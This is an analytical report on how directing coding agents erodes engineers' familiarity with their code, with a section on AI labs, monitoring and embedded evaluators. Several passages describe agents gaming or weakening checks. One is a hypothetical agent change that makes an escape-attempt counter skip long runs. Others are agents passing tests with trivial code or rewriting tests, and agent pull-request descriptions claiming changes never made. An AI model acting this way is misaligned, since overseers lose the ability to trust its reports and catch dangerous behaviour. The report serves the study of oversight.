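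Directing agents keeps that wider understanding in use. To ask an agent for quarterly plans, an engineer has to know what the sales department promised and what should happen to a customer who cancels in the second month. She still reads complaints and talks to the bank. She needs to do all this no matter who types the code, so her knowledge of the system's purpose and of the business probably lasts longest. This is mostly inference, because nobody has tested overseers after months of such work. Research from before coding agents gives it a little support, suggesting that developers forget methods sooner than they forget the business domain.

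Matching business rules to the code that implements them is harder. In the website experiment by Balepur and colleagues, all the students had the rules of the game, but those who used an agent were worse than the others at saying what a snippet of their code was for. An engineer in the same position knows that customers who upgrade mid-month pay a partial charge, but not which function calculates it. She can find the function in a few minutes. An outside reviewer first has to learn that mid-month upgrades exist and what the company promised about them before knowing what to look for.

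### Explaining why the code is as it is

The engineer can justify what she asked for, but not the choices she left to the agent and accepted without thinking about them.

Storey writes that people capture intent best at the moment of a key decision, and that recovering it later can be difficult and sometimes impossible. A team can tidy messy code years later, but it can't look up a reason that nobody recorded. Some agent-written code never had a human reason behind it, so neither the overseer nor an outside reviewer can find one, however long they study the code.

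The insider might keep one small advantage even there. Suppose the billing service sends invoices in batches of 500. An outsider may spend an hour checking whether somebody chose this number in response to an outage. An engineer who remembers accepting the number without discussion knows she can change it. But after several hundred pull requests, she probably doesn't remember which choices she merely accepted.

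The evidence on this ability is testimony from Storey, who describes her students, and from the practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues. One practitioner writes, "the codebase persists. The justification does not." No experiment has tested the ability, so the claim that overseers never acquire many of these reasons is an inference from how the work is organised.

### Responding to a request for change

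Responding well to a new demand requires knowing both the business and the program's structure. When the sales department asks for quarterly plans, the engineer knows that the service handles annual plans, because she requested them. But she may not know whether the agent made the billing period a setting or wrote special handling for annual customers in a dozen places. In either case, the agent can add quarterly plans the way it added annual ones and produce correct invoices.

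An overseer needs to know the program's structure to judge whether an agent's change fits, but directing agents gives her few chances to learn it. This is probably the ability in which she most resembles an outside reviewer.

One experimental result seems to contradict this. In Balepur and colleagues' study, participants who used agents predicted the effects of changes to their code as well as the others did. But each question showed the snippet and asked what a change to it would do, such as making a loop skip the last row of the board. Anyone who reads JavaScript could work that out without having seen the file before, so the questions tested reading more than familiarity, and an outside reviewer might have scored about as well.

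The engineer can study the structure when she needs it. Naur described rebuilding a theory to fit an existing program text as difficult, frustrating and slow, partly because the new programmer's theory will most likely differ from the original. With agent-written code, there may be no earlier human theory for hers to conflict with, but in that case nobody can tell her when she has misunderstood.

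### A measurement of all three positions

Oertel and colleagues are the only researchers so far to have compared people on code they wrote, code they prompted for and code they had never seen. These conditions correspond roughly to the engineer who writes her system, the overseer and the outside reviewer. The researchers estimated that people needed 32.5 seconds per planted error in code they had written, 41.6 seconds in code they had prompted for and 87.2 seconds in code they had never seen. Prompting for the code instead of writing it therefore lost people 9.1 seconds of the 54.7-second insider advantage, or 17%.

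That percentage depends on the scale. The researchers fitted their model to the logarithm of the time, which compares ratios instead of differences. On that scale the loss is ln(41.6/32.5) ÷ ln(87.2/32.5), or about 25%. Other measures from the same experiment give other answers:

| Measure | Own code | Chat-model code | Unseen code | Share of the insider advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per error, estimated | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 | 17% (25% on the logarithmic scale) |
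| Seconds per error, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 | 33% |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% | 39% |
| Wrong markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% | 10% |

A few very slow searches, all in chat-model or unseen code, raise the simple averages. The row on errors found probably matters most to an overseer, whose job is to catch errors. With 35 participants, every figure in the last column is rough. On the logarithmic scale, the data are consistent with a loss anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

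In all four rows, people who had prompted for the code were closer to its author than to a stranger. Nine of them nevertheless said that generated code usually feels more like unknown code to them, and one described having an "outsider perspective" on it. Three were certain that no amount of effort would give them the understanding they get from writing code themselves.

The ten minutes that prompting saved would make up for about twenty searches of the same function that each took thirty seconds longer. But people who had prompted also missed one more error for every three functions, each of which contained four errors in the experiment. If each missed error later takes more than about half an hour to deal with, the saving is gone. Real functions contain fewer errors, so the break-even time per error is longer, but a billing error that charges customers twice takes far more than half an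 hour to deal with.

### Why a short experiment may understate the loss

Each task was a single method that participants could see whole, so they didn't need to know how the parts of a system fit together, knowledge that Storey's students lacked. Three participants saw little or no difference on tasks this small but expected a larger one on larger tasks. Five thought the errors they had made while programming helped them later, because they knew where to look. An agent that tests and repairs its own work gives people fewer chances to learn from errors.

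The search also took place in the same session, after a single piece of generated code. If the loss compounds from one request to the next, such an experiment will not detect the compounding.

However, part of the authors' lead in the experiment came from remembering exact wording, which they too would forget in time.

The experiment also didn't measure the advantage of knowing what the code should do, which is the knowledge an overseer is most likely to keep. Participants could see the task description during every search, so even those reading code they had never seen knew exactly what it should do. A real outside reviewer has to find that out. If the experiment had counted that work, the insider advantage would have been larger, and prompting would have removed a smaller share of it.

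### How familiarity might run down over a year

No study has followed a team through the switch from writing code to directing agents. The following model is only an illustration, and its parameters are invented. Let F be the share of the codebase that the team knows, c the share that somebody or some agent rewrites each month, d the share of their knowledge that people forget each month, and g the share of new code that people come to understand. The team's familiarity a month later is

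F′ = (1 − c)(1 − d)F + cg

The product (1 − c)(1 − d)F is the code the team knew that nobody rewrote or forgot, and cg is the new code that somebody understands. If c, d and g stay constant, F settles at cg ÷ (1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)).

Suppose that each month the team rewrites a tenth of the code (c = 0.10) and forgets 2% of what it knows (d = 0.02). While the engineers write the code themselves and understand 90% of it, F settles near 0.76. Agents then take over the writing at the same pace, and people come to understand only 30% of the new code. F falls gradually toward 0.25 because much of the old code is still there. It is about 0.49 after six months and 0.37 after twelve.

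Suppose any reviewer needs 20 minutes to judge a change to code she knows, and two more hours if she has to learn the code first. An outside reviewer always needs the extra two hours. If each in-house review goes to an engineer who knows the code whenever there is one, in-house overseers spend an average of 120 × (1 − F) minutes per review learning the code, where F is the share of reviews for which such an engineer exists.

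| | F | Context cost of one review | Whole review | Time saved against an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.76 | 28 min | 48 min | 92 min |
| After 6 months | 0.49 | 61 min | 81 min | 59 min |
| After 12 months | 0.37 | 76 min | 96 min | 44 min |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 89 min | 109 min | 31 min |

With these numbers, the overseer never quite becomes an outside reviewer. She ends up with a third of her former advantage, and her average review takes more than twice as long as before.

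As long as c and d don't change at the switch, F settles in proportion to g, so cutting g from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts familiarity to a third, whatever the values of c and d. The absolute levels are much less certain, particularly because of d. A constant monthly rate has some support, since *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) cites a 28-day memory experiment in which exponential forgetting fitted best. But the curve that Krüger and colleagues estimated for developers who had worked on a file on a single day implies a d of about 0.37. At that rate, even engineers who write everything themselves would settle at about 0.21, and the agents' overseers at 0.07. The 2% rate is for a team that keeps returning to its code. An overseer who returns to it less often would forget faster, which the model leaves out.

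A team can reach g = 0.3 without becoming careless. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the total number of pull requests tripled. Suppose the billing team likewise keeps learning code equal to 9% of the codebase each month, while agents raise the share they rewrite each month from 10% to 30%. Then g is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3, and F falls to about 0.34 within six months.

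Oertel and colleagues' results suggest a smaller loss of familiarity for people who prompt for one function at a time and fit it in themselves. The errors found and the estimated seconds suggest that these people keep between 61% and 83% of the understanding they would get from writing the code. If so, g lies between about 0.55 and 0.75, and F settles between 0.46 and 0.64. This extrapolates far beyond a laboratory result, but it shows how much familiarity depends on what overseers do with each change.

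### What the insider still has

The model includes only knowledge of code, but an insider can also ask colleagues. An engineer who knows nothing about the tax rules in the billing service may know who handled the last tax change and get an answer within minutes. Psychologists call this knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory." An outside reviewer has to find out whom to ask, and may not realize there is anything to ask about.

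She also knows what the company is trying to do and what has gone wrong before. She can look for a familiar danger, such as customers paying twice, without knowing the code.

An in-house overseer can lose these assets too. Storey lists the loss of transactive memory among the signs of cognitive debt, because people who each ask an AI their questions lose track of what their colleagues understand. The engineer who once asked a colleague about tax may now ask the agent, and after a year neither engineer knows what the other knows. Knowledge of past incidents also grows only while people still deal with incidents.

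### An outdated picture

An insider's knowledge can also do harm. In the model, she loses familiarity when she forgets code and when agents rewrite code she knew. If she forgets code, she feels unsure and looks it up. If an agent rewrites it, she still remembers the old version clearly, so she is unlikely to notice that her memory is now wrong. With the parameters above, rewriting accounts for about 85% of each month's loss, and after a year agents would have rewritten roughly 72% of the code at least once. Many of those rewrites wouldn't change the program's behaviour, so some of what she remembers would still be right.

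Suppose an agent moves the billing service's payment retries into a shared module whose standard wait is one hour. The engineer still believes that the service waits 24 hours, and when the next change relies on that wait, she approves it in ten minutes. An outside reviewer who has never heard of the bank's late confirmations might not see the danger, but she would at least open the module and read that the wait is one hour.

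In Storey's description of such a moment, someone on a team makes a change and gets a result they didn't expect. She considers this a reliable signal of cognitive debt, though it appears only after the change.

It is unclear how often insiders are overconfident. Before the error search in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the median participant rated their understanding of the generated code at 5 out of 5, and the group then missed a fifth of its errors. But the median rating was also 5 for their own code, in which they missed fewer errors, and higher ratings went with faster searches. Among Balepur and colleagues' students, ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores, which counts against strong overconfidence, at least a few minutes after the work. Nobody rewrote the code in either experiment between the time people learned it and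 the time they rated themselves, so neither tests whether people are overconfident when their knowledge of the code is out of date.

Employers can also overestimate how well their engineers know a system. A company expects to pay for the days an outside reviewer spends learning it, but doesn't set aside such days for an engineer who has worked on the billing service for four years, because it assumes she already knows it. Storey describes a related paradox in which developers lack the time to build the understanding that would save them time, because their organisations expect rapid gains from AI and don't invest in learning.

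In the model, the average review takes 96 minutes twelve months after the switch, but the schedule may still allow only the old 48. That leaves 28 minutes per review for learning code, enough to learn it properly in fewer than one review in four. About 63% of reviews now need that learning, so in about 40% of all reviews the engineer would approve a change to code that she neither knew nor had learned, and her approval would be recorded as that of an experienced insider.

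### What an outside reviewer brings

An outside reviewer expects not to know the code. She has no old answer to rely on, so she asks what the 24-hour wait is for, and she can refuse to sign until someone explains it. On GitHub, the developer who started the agent is often the only person to examine its pull request, and someone who asked for a feature may read the code as doing what she asked for. An outside reviewer didn't request the change and usually has no deadline for the feature, so she may judge it more independently.

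This argument is inferred from incentives, since none of the studies had in-house overseers and outside reviewers judge the same changes. Independence is also less useful to someone who lacks context.

An outsider can gain some of that context, but much of it comes from the insiders, as Naur argued about newcomers in general. If the insiders no longer have it, she can still read the code, but nobody can correct her if she misunderstands it. Storey describes teams whose documents record what the code does but not why, and whose members struggle to help newcomers.

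An outside reviewer therefore becomes slower as the insiders forget, which distorts the comparison between them. Suppose that, a year after the switch, learning an unfamiliar part of the billing service takes three hours instead of two because nobody is left to ask. An outside review now takes 200 minutes and the overseer's takes about 134 on average, so she saves 66 minutes. If the learning time had stayed at two hours, she would have saved only 44. A company that tracked only this difference would think its engineers had kept more of their advantage, even though both kinds of reviewer had become slower.

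## What is known about AI laboratories whose models write their code?

An AI laboratory's codebase includes the programs that train its next models, test them for dangerous behaviour and monitor them at work. Staff oversee this code, but the laboratory's own models now write much of it. Staff can check changes without much effort only while they know the code well.

Suppose a program counts how often a new model tries to break out of the closed environment it runs in. To save time, an agent tidying the program makes it skip any run that exceeds a time limit, and the program's tests still pass. An engineer who knows that escape attempts usually come late in long runs would reject the change immediately. Without her, the count drops and the model looks safer than it is. Unlike a double charge, which a customer would report, the missed escape attempts would prompt no complaints.

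The agent that makes such a change may also run on a model closely related to the one being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which models build their successors without people. It raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment, or behaviour the developers did not intend, could compound from model to model, "growing more frequent but less understood".

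### What the published figures count

Several figures describe how much AI does at Anthropic. They all come from the company or its employees, and they count different things.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude |
| 90% or more | Leaders' public estimate | All code, including scripts and experiments |
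| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Lines merged per engineer per day |
| 26% | August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" while a person supervises |
| About 12 times | October 2026 | Employees' own estimates of how much more they get done with AI |

The 80% figure probably understates the share of merged lines that people didn't write, because Anthropic's method of attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code generated by other programs. The higher estimate has drawn more doubt. In autumn 2025 Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that AI was writing 90% of the company's code at that time. The production figure is more useful for judging familiarity, since nobody needs to remember a script that ran once. But it shows only where the lines came from, not whether engineers have read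 them.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The number of lines still matters for familiarity, because someone learning the code has to read even the lines that add little value. The June essay reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

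The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model rated the category on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

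The company therefore used its own model to rate how much its model does. The ratings also assume supervision, so a task counts as AL4 whether the supervisor understood the result or only saw that it worked.

### Less automated than the headlines suggest

In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with roughly two-thirds at AL3, where a person directs the AI closely. But the share at AL4 has risen from below 1% in February, so the supervisors' role is changing fast.

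METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with much uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and that AI's fully autonomous contributions are still secondary, though there are signs that these will soon grow.

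The same employees estimated their own gain at around 12 times in informal Slack polls. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. OpenAI still describes an automated AI researcher as a goal for March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

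One of Anthropic's own tests also suggests what people still contribute. The company chose 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and had models suggest the next step from the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

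Directing agents keeps researchers practiced at deciding what to try next. But a researcher can be good at this without knowing how the program that runs her experiments works, so low automation of research doesn't show that staff remain familiar with the code.

### What staff say about their own understanding

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. It also compared 200,000 Claude Code session records from February and August. More than half of the survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

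Some interviewees described becoming less familiar with their code and tools. One said that an engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out not to matter, but meanwhile "you're building a model of how the system works". Engineers build much less of that understanding when Claude goes straight to the problem. Another interviewee could once recall a tool's settings instantly when talking with teammates but now had to ask the AI. Some people spent longer on tasks with Claude than without it, partly because it took effort to understand code they hadn't written.

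Familiarity with the code was also a reason not to delegate. One employee would not use Claude for a task of under ten minutes, because explaining how the team's codebase worked would take longer than doing the task. So in 2025, people at Anthropic still had knowledge of their code that the model lacked.

The study's best-known idea is the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervision requires the coding skills that people may lose by using Claude. One respondent worried less about losing those skills for their own sake than about being able to use AI safely without them. These are general skills, and a laboratory could make up for their loss by hiring excellent programmers. But the new hires would still lack the knowledge of the laboratory's systems that its staff used to gain by debugging.

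Employees disagreed about how serious either loss was. Some found that faster experiments taught them more, and one said they had lost skills but expected to recover them if needed. Others occasionally worked without Claude to maintain their skills. One engineer said they now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude, while about half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team worked together.

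In the session records, the average longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in six months, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. With fewer messages, people have fewer chances to notice what the agent is doing, though the drop can also mean that their instructions were clearer.

All of this was self-reported by people who chose to answer. Sixty-eight replied to posts on internal channels, and 64 more responded when the researchers wrote to 207 people directly. The answers were not anonymous, which may have led employees to describe their employer's product more favorably. The models they used are now long out of date, and Claude Code had been available for only about six months at the time.

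*When AI builds itself* also quotes a few employee remarks from May 2026. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks for reasons they can't see: "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Anthropic selected these quotations from internal discussions, so they show that such experiences occur there but not how often.

The essay also describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and Claude found the obscure debugging option responsible by trying one setting after another. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. An engineer who spent those days on the problem would have learned a good deal about how training jobs fail. Some delegated tasks don't cause this loss of knowledge. In April 2026 Claude made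 over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, probably nobody would have done this work or learned anything from it.

Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', where "good" includes being clear enough for another engineer to build on. Their opinion is about how easy the code would be to learn, and it doesn't show how much of the code anyone has learned.

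No laboratory appears to have published a test of whether its staff can explain the systems they run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people can oversee and stop agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. For the second, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. These figures are useful for tracking dangerous actions, but they do not measure whether staff understand the code, because a monitor would not block an agent from merging a correct, harmless change that nobody had read.

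### Evaluators who come in from outside

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for embedding evaluators. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before release, but the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July caused trouble much earlier in development. Testing a model also can't reveal risks that come from the company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every place where a model runs.

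Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish.

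METR's assessment of the speed of research, published on 5 November, gives some idea of how much time outsiders need to understand a lab's work. It began before the embedding and is separate from it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 1,100 working hours to answer a few questions about the pace of progress and review one part of a company risk report. Much of that time went into analysis, and the subject was mostly benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers, so the hours don't measure how long it takes to learn a codebase. The assessment does show that outsiders with generous access still rely on insiders to explain things.

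METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) provided an outside judgment that insiders could not easily supply. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily pass on the context they acquire, however, so the next reviewer has to start again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

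Embedded evaluators should do better than visitors because they stay. If the six evaluators had to judge the 50 transcripts that reach a person each week, and each transcript took the times invented for the billing service (two hours to learn the relevant system and 20 minutes to judge), they would need about 117 hours a week, nearly half of their working time. Staff who knew every system would need 17 hours, and staff who knew about half of them, like the billing engineers six months after the switch, would need about 68. After some months the evaluators would need fewer hours too, because they would recognise systems they had seen before.

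Several things would slow the independent researchers down. They read and ask questions but don't build or repair the systems, so they miss what employees once learned by doing that work. Agents keep rewriting the code the researchers have learned. However long they study a piece of training code, they won't learn the reasons for it if those lie in the model's architecture, which they normally can't see. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that employee-level access brings as many documents as an employee receives, and that six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up.

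Anthropic compares placing independent evaluators inside the company to bank supervision. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the argument is that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside it. The comparison assumes that a company's staff understand its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. That gap would also shrink if the company's staff came to understand less. An evaluator might then ask an engineer why a monitoring program skips long runs, and the engineer might not know because Claude wrote it.

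## Can tests, specifications and AI explanations replace human familiarity?

When no engineer knows why a program skips long runs, someone could still ask an AI to explain it, or check the program against its specification and run the tests. Some programmers think this is enough for most software, and that engineers can safely work without being familiar with their code.

### The case for forgetting

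Haldar, whose essay calls cognitive debt a lament, argues from abstraction. A good abstraction lets people think about a larger problem because they can safely forget the details underneath. Nobody who builds an app also keeps the compiler, operating system and processor in mind, and a theory of the program has to leave most of that out to fit in a human head. He thinks people should understand the layer that matters for the decision in front of them. He also compares the debt to a mortgage. A startup may be taking a worthwhile risk when it gives up some understanding to find out quickly what its customers want.

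Quigley, who manages an engineering team at the software company Sanity, describes a similar history in *We don't write code anymore*. He divides programming into four generations: assembly language, high-level languages, frameworks and cloud services, and now work with AI. He writes that each change looked suspicious at first but was worth it because software became cheaper to build. His engineers all have at least ten years' experience, and one estimated that they still wrote 1% of their code by hand.

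The full argument is that people need to know only what the system should do and how to check that it does. Its premises are that programmers have worked for decades without reading machine code or the inside of the libraries they use, and that agents can now read a codebase afresh far faster than a person can, so nobody has to remember it from one month to the next. The three billing engineers would maintain the specification and the checks, and would read the service's code no more often than they read machine code.

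A small team at StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, forbids people to write or review code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Ordinary tests were not enough, because agents passed some of them with code that just returned "true", and an agent can also rewrite a test stored in the codebase. The team now writes scenarios describing how customers use the product, often keeps them outside the codebase, and has an AI judge what share of the attempts at them would probably satisfy the user. It also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy gives no figures on faults or repairs, so his account doesn't show how reliable the software is.

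### Is an agent like a compiler?

Developers can ignore machine code because the definition of the programming language settles what a program means, and the compiler reliably produces machine code that behaves accordingly. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on language models and compilers, describes a model that turns a plain-language description into a program as "the ultimate compiler front-end", but such a description rarely settles what the program should do. For example, "Add annual plans" leaves open whether a customer who upgrades mid-month pays immediately or at the next renewal, and how much she gets back if she cancels partway through the year. The agent decides these details, and it may decide them differently the next time it gets the same request.

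Haldar accepts this for most software. He thinks people can already discard the code and regenerate it from the specification for some kinds of app, but not in most cases. Until they can do so in most cases, he argues, the automation is almost good enough, and its supervisors must catch rare failures without routine practice, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

Quigley's own practice also fits the comparison badly, because nobody reviews a compiler's output the way he reviews an agent's code. He wants pull requests of about 500 lines and thinks the process has failed if one reaches 10,000, because nobody will review it properly. Before he passes a change to a colleague, he has to know what changed and why. His team treats an agent's code much as it would treat a colleague's, so its experience is better evidence for careful review than for forgetting the code.

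The comparison with libraries has a different weakness. A developer who has never looked inside a library relies on other people who know it and can repair it. The billing service has only its three engineers, and if they lose their familiarity with the code, no other team has it.

Researchers have tried to make a language model behave more like a compiler. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, propose a language in which people write only specifications. A model writes the code together with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a conventional program, the verifier, checks the proof. The specification must also be unambiguous, which they define like this:

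pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

Here pre(x) means that x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) means that the output o satisfies the specification for x. Any two outputs that satisfy the specification for the same input must be identical. The model also has to prove that a satisfactory output exists. To specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, a programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Only one value meets both conditions. Without the first condition, any large enough number would fit, so the model could not prove that the specification was unambiguous and the system would reject it.

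Under this rule, the model can write different code each time without changing what the program computes. This suggests that the main problem with the compiler comparison is that people's instructions are ambiguous, more than that agents are unpredictable, since even a perfectly repeatable agent would have to guess what "annual plans" means.

An unambiguous specification would force someone at the billing company to decide what happens to a customer who upgrades on the twelfth, but it wouldn't tell her whether she had decided well. The verifier would accept a rule that retries a failed payment after one hour as readily as one that waits 24 hours, because both are unambiguous and the reason for the longer wait is how the bank behaves. Henniger and colleagues don't claim that their approach ends all bugs. They note that the model still determines how fast the program runs, and that a fault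 in the verifier would leave the model's code unchecked. Djinnlang is a proof of concept, and few companies work from specifications like these.

### What passes the tests

Most teams rely on tests, but Osmani points out that nobody tests for behaviour they haven't thought of, such as an item on a screen turning completely transparent while someone drags it. If an agent changes how a program behaves and updates hundreds of tests to match, the team also can't tell from passing tests whether all those updates were right.

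METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-generated changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes, most of which had passed, without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness.

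Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers used the kind of knowledge that people can do without, according to the argument for forgetting.

The size of the gap is probably out of date. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which had improved on the previous Claude model mainly in code quality. Each agent also had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can respond to criticism, and METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do. However, the problems were small, with human-written solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, and a large change gives an agent more opportunities to do something that no test covers.

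Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. A team that threw away its code and kept only the tests might therefore see a correct rewrite fail.

Written specifications have a similar gap. Osmani argues that a specification detailed enough to describe a program completely is more or less the program, written in a language that no computer can run. He adds that people often discover what they need only while building it. The specifications of Henniger and colleagues partly answer his argument, because they lead to running programs and are often shorter than the code. For example, a specification for sorting a list needs only two conditions, that the result contains the same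 items and that they are in order. A billing service probably has fewer rules that can be stated this briefly, because many of them record separate decisions about tax, refunds and individual promises to customers.

### Can people judge a specification?

Even if people could rely on knowing the specifications and checks instead of the code, they would have to be good at judging them. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two meetings of researchers and practitioners, each with roughly 30 to 40 participants. The participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI code with little scrutiny, and the paper concludes that specifications a machine can check will become the main basis for trust. Since AI can draft those too, the engineer's job would be to decide whether they describe what people want.

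An experiment suggests that programmers have trouble judging AI-written assertions, which are short statements that check whether a function's result is right. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge such assertions in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. In one of their examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The AI-written assertion was supposed to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. If the only close numbers in the list were two fives, the function would correctly report a close pair, but the assertion would raise an error.

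Each participant saw ten functions, half of them with an incorrect assertion. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. When ten other developers thought aloud during the same kind of task, they often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description, which may be why they missed errors in the logic.

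The functions were short and unfamiliar, and the assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A billing engineer might do much better with a rule about payments, because she knows what ought to happen. But she would then be relying on her familiarity with the business, so the argument for letting engineers forget the code holds only if she keeps that familiarity.

### Do explanations restore understanding or only confidence?

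An agent can quickly tell an engineer which function calculates the charge for a mid-month upgrade. If the answer is right, this restores much of the first ability Naur described, matching the program to the activities it serves. The reasons behind the code are harder to recover. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) observes that assistants often explain what code does but not why it suits the project or which alternatives they considered. Participants in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) made the same complaint about agents that change several files at once, and added that code an agent was unsure about looks the same as code it was sure about.

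An explanation from the agent that wrote the code is also not independent evidence about the code. If the agent misunderstood the request, its explanation will probably repeat the misunderstanding. The explanation can still be useful, because a wrong assumption may be easier to notice in a sentence than in 200 lines of code. But an engineer who reads that the agent assumed all annual customers renew in January will recognize the mistake only if she already knows that they don't.

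Agents' descriptions are usually accurate about what changed. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 agent pull requests and found that the description clearly failed to match the code in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the descriptions that annotators judged at least partly inconsistent, the most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made. The true rate is uncertain because, in a hand-checked sample, the automatic method found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. The method relies on clues such as a description that mentions tests when no test file changed, so it could not detect a false reason for a real change.

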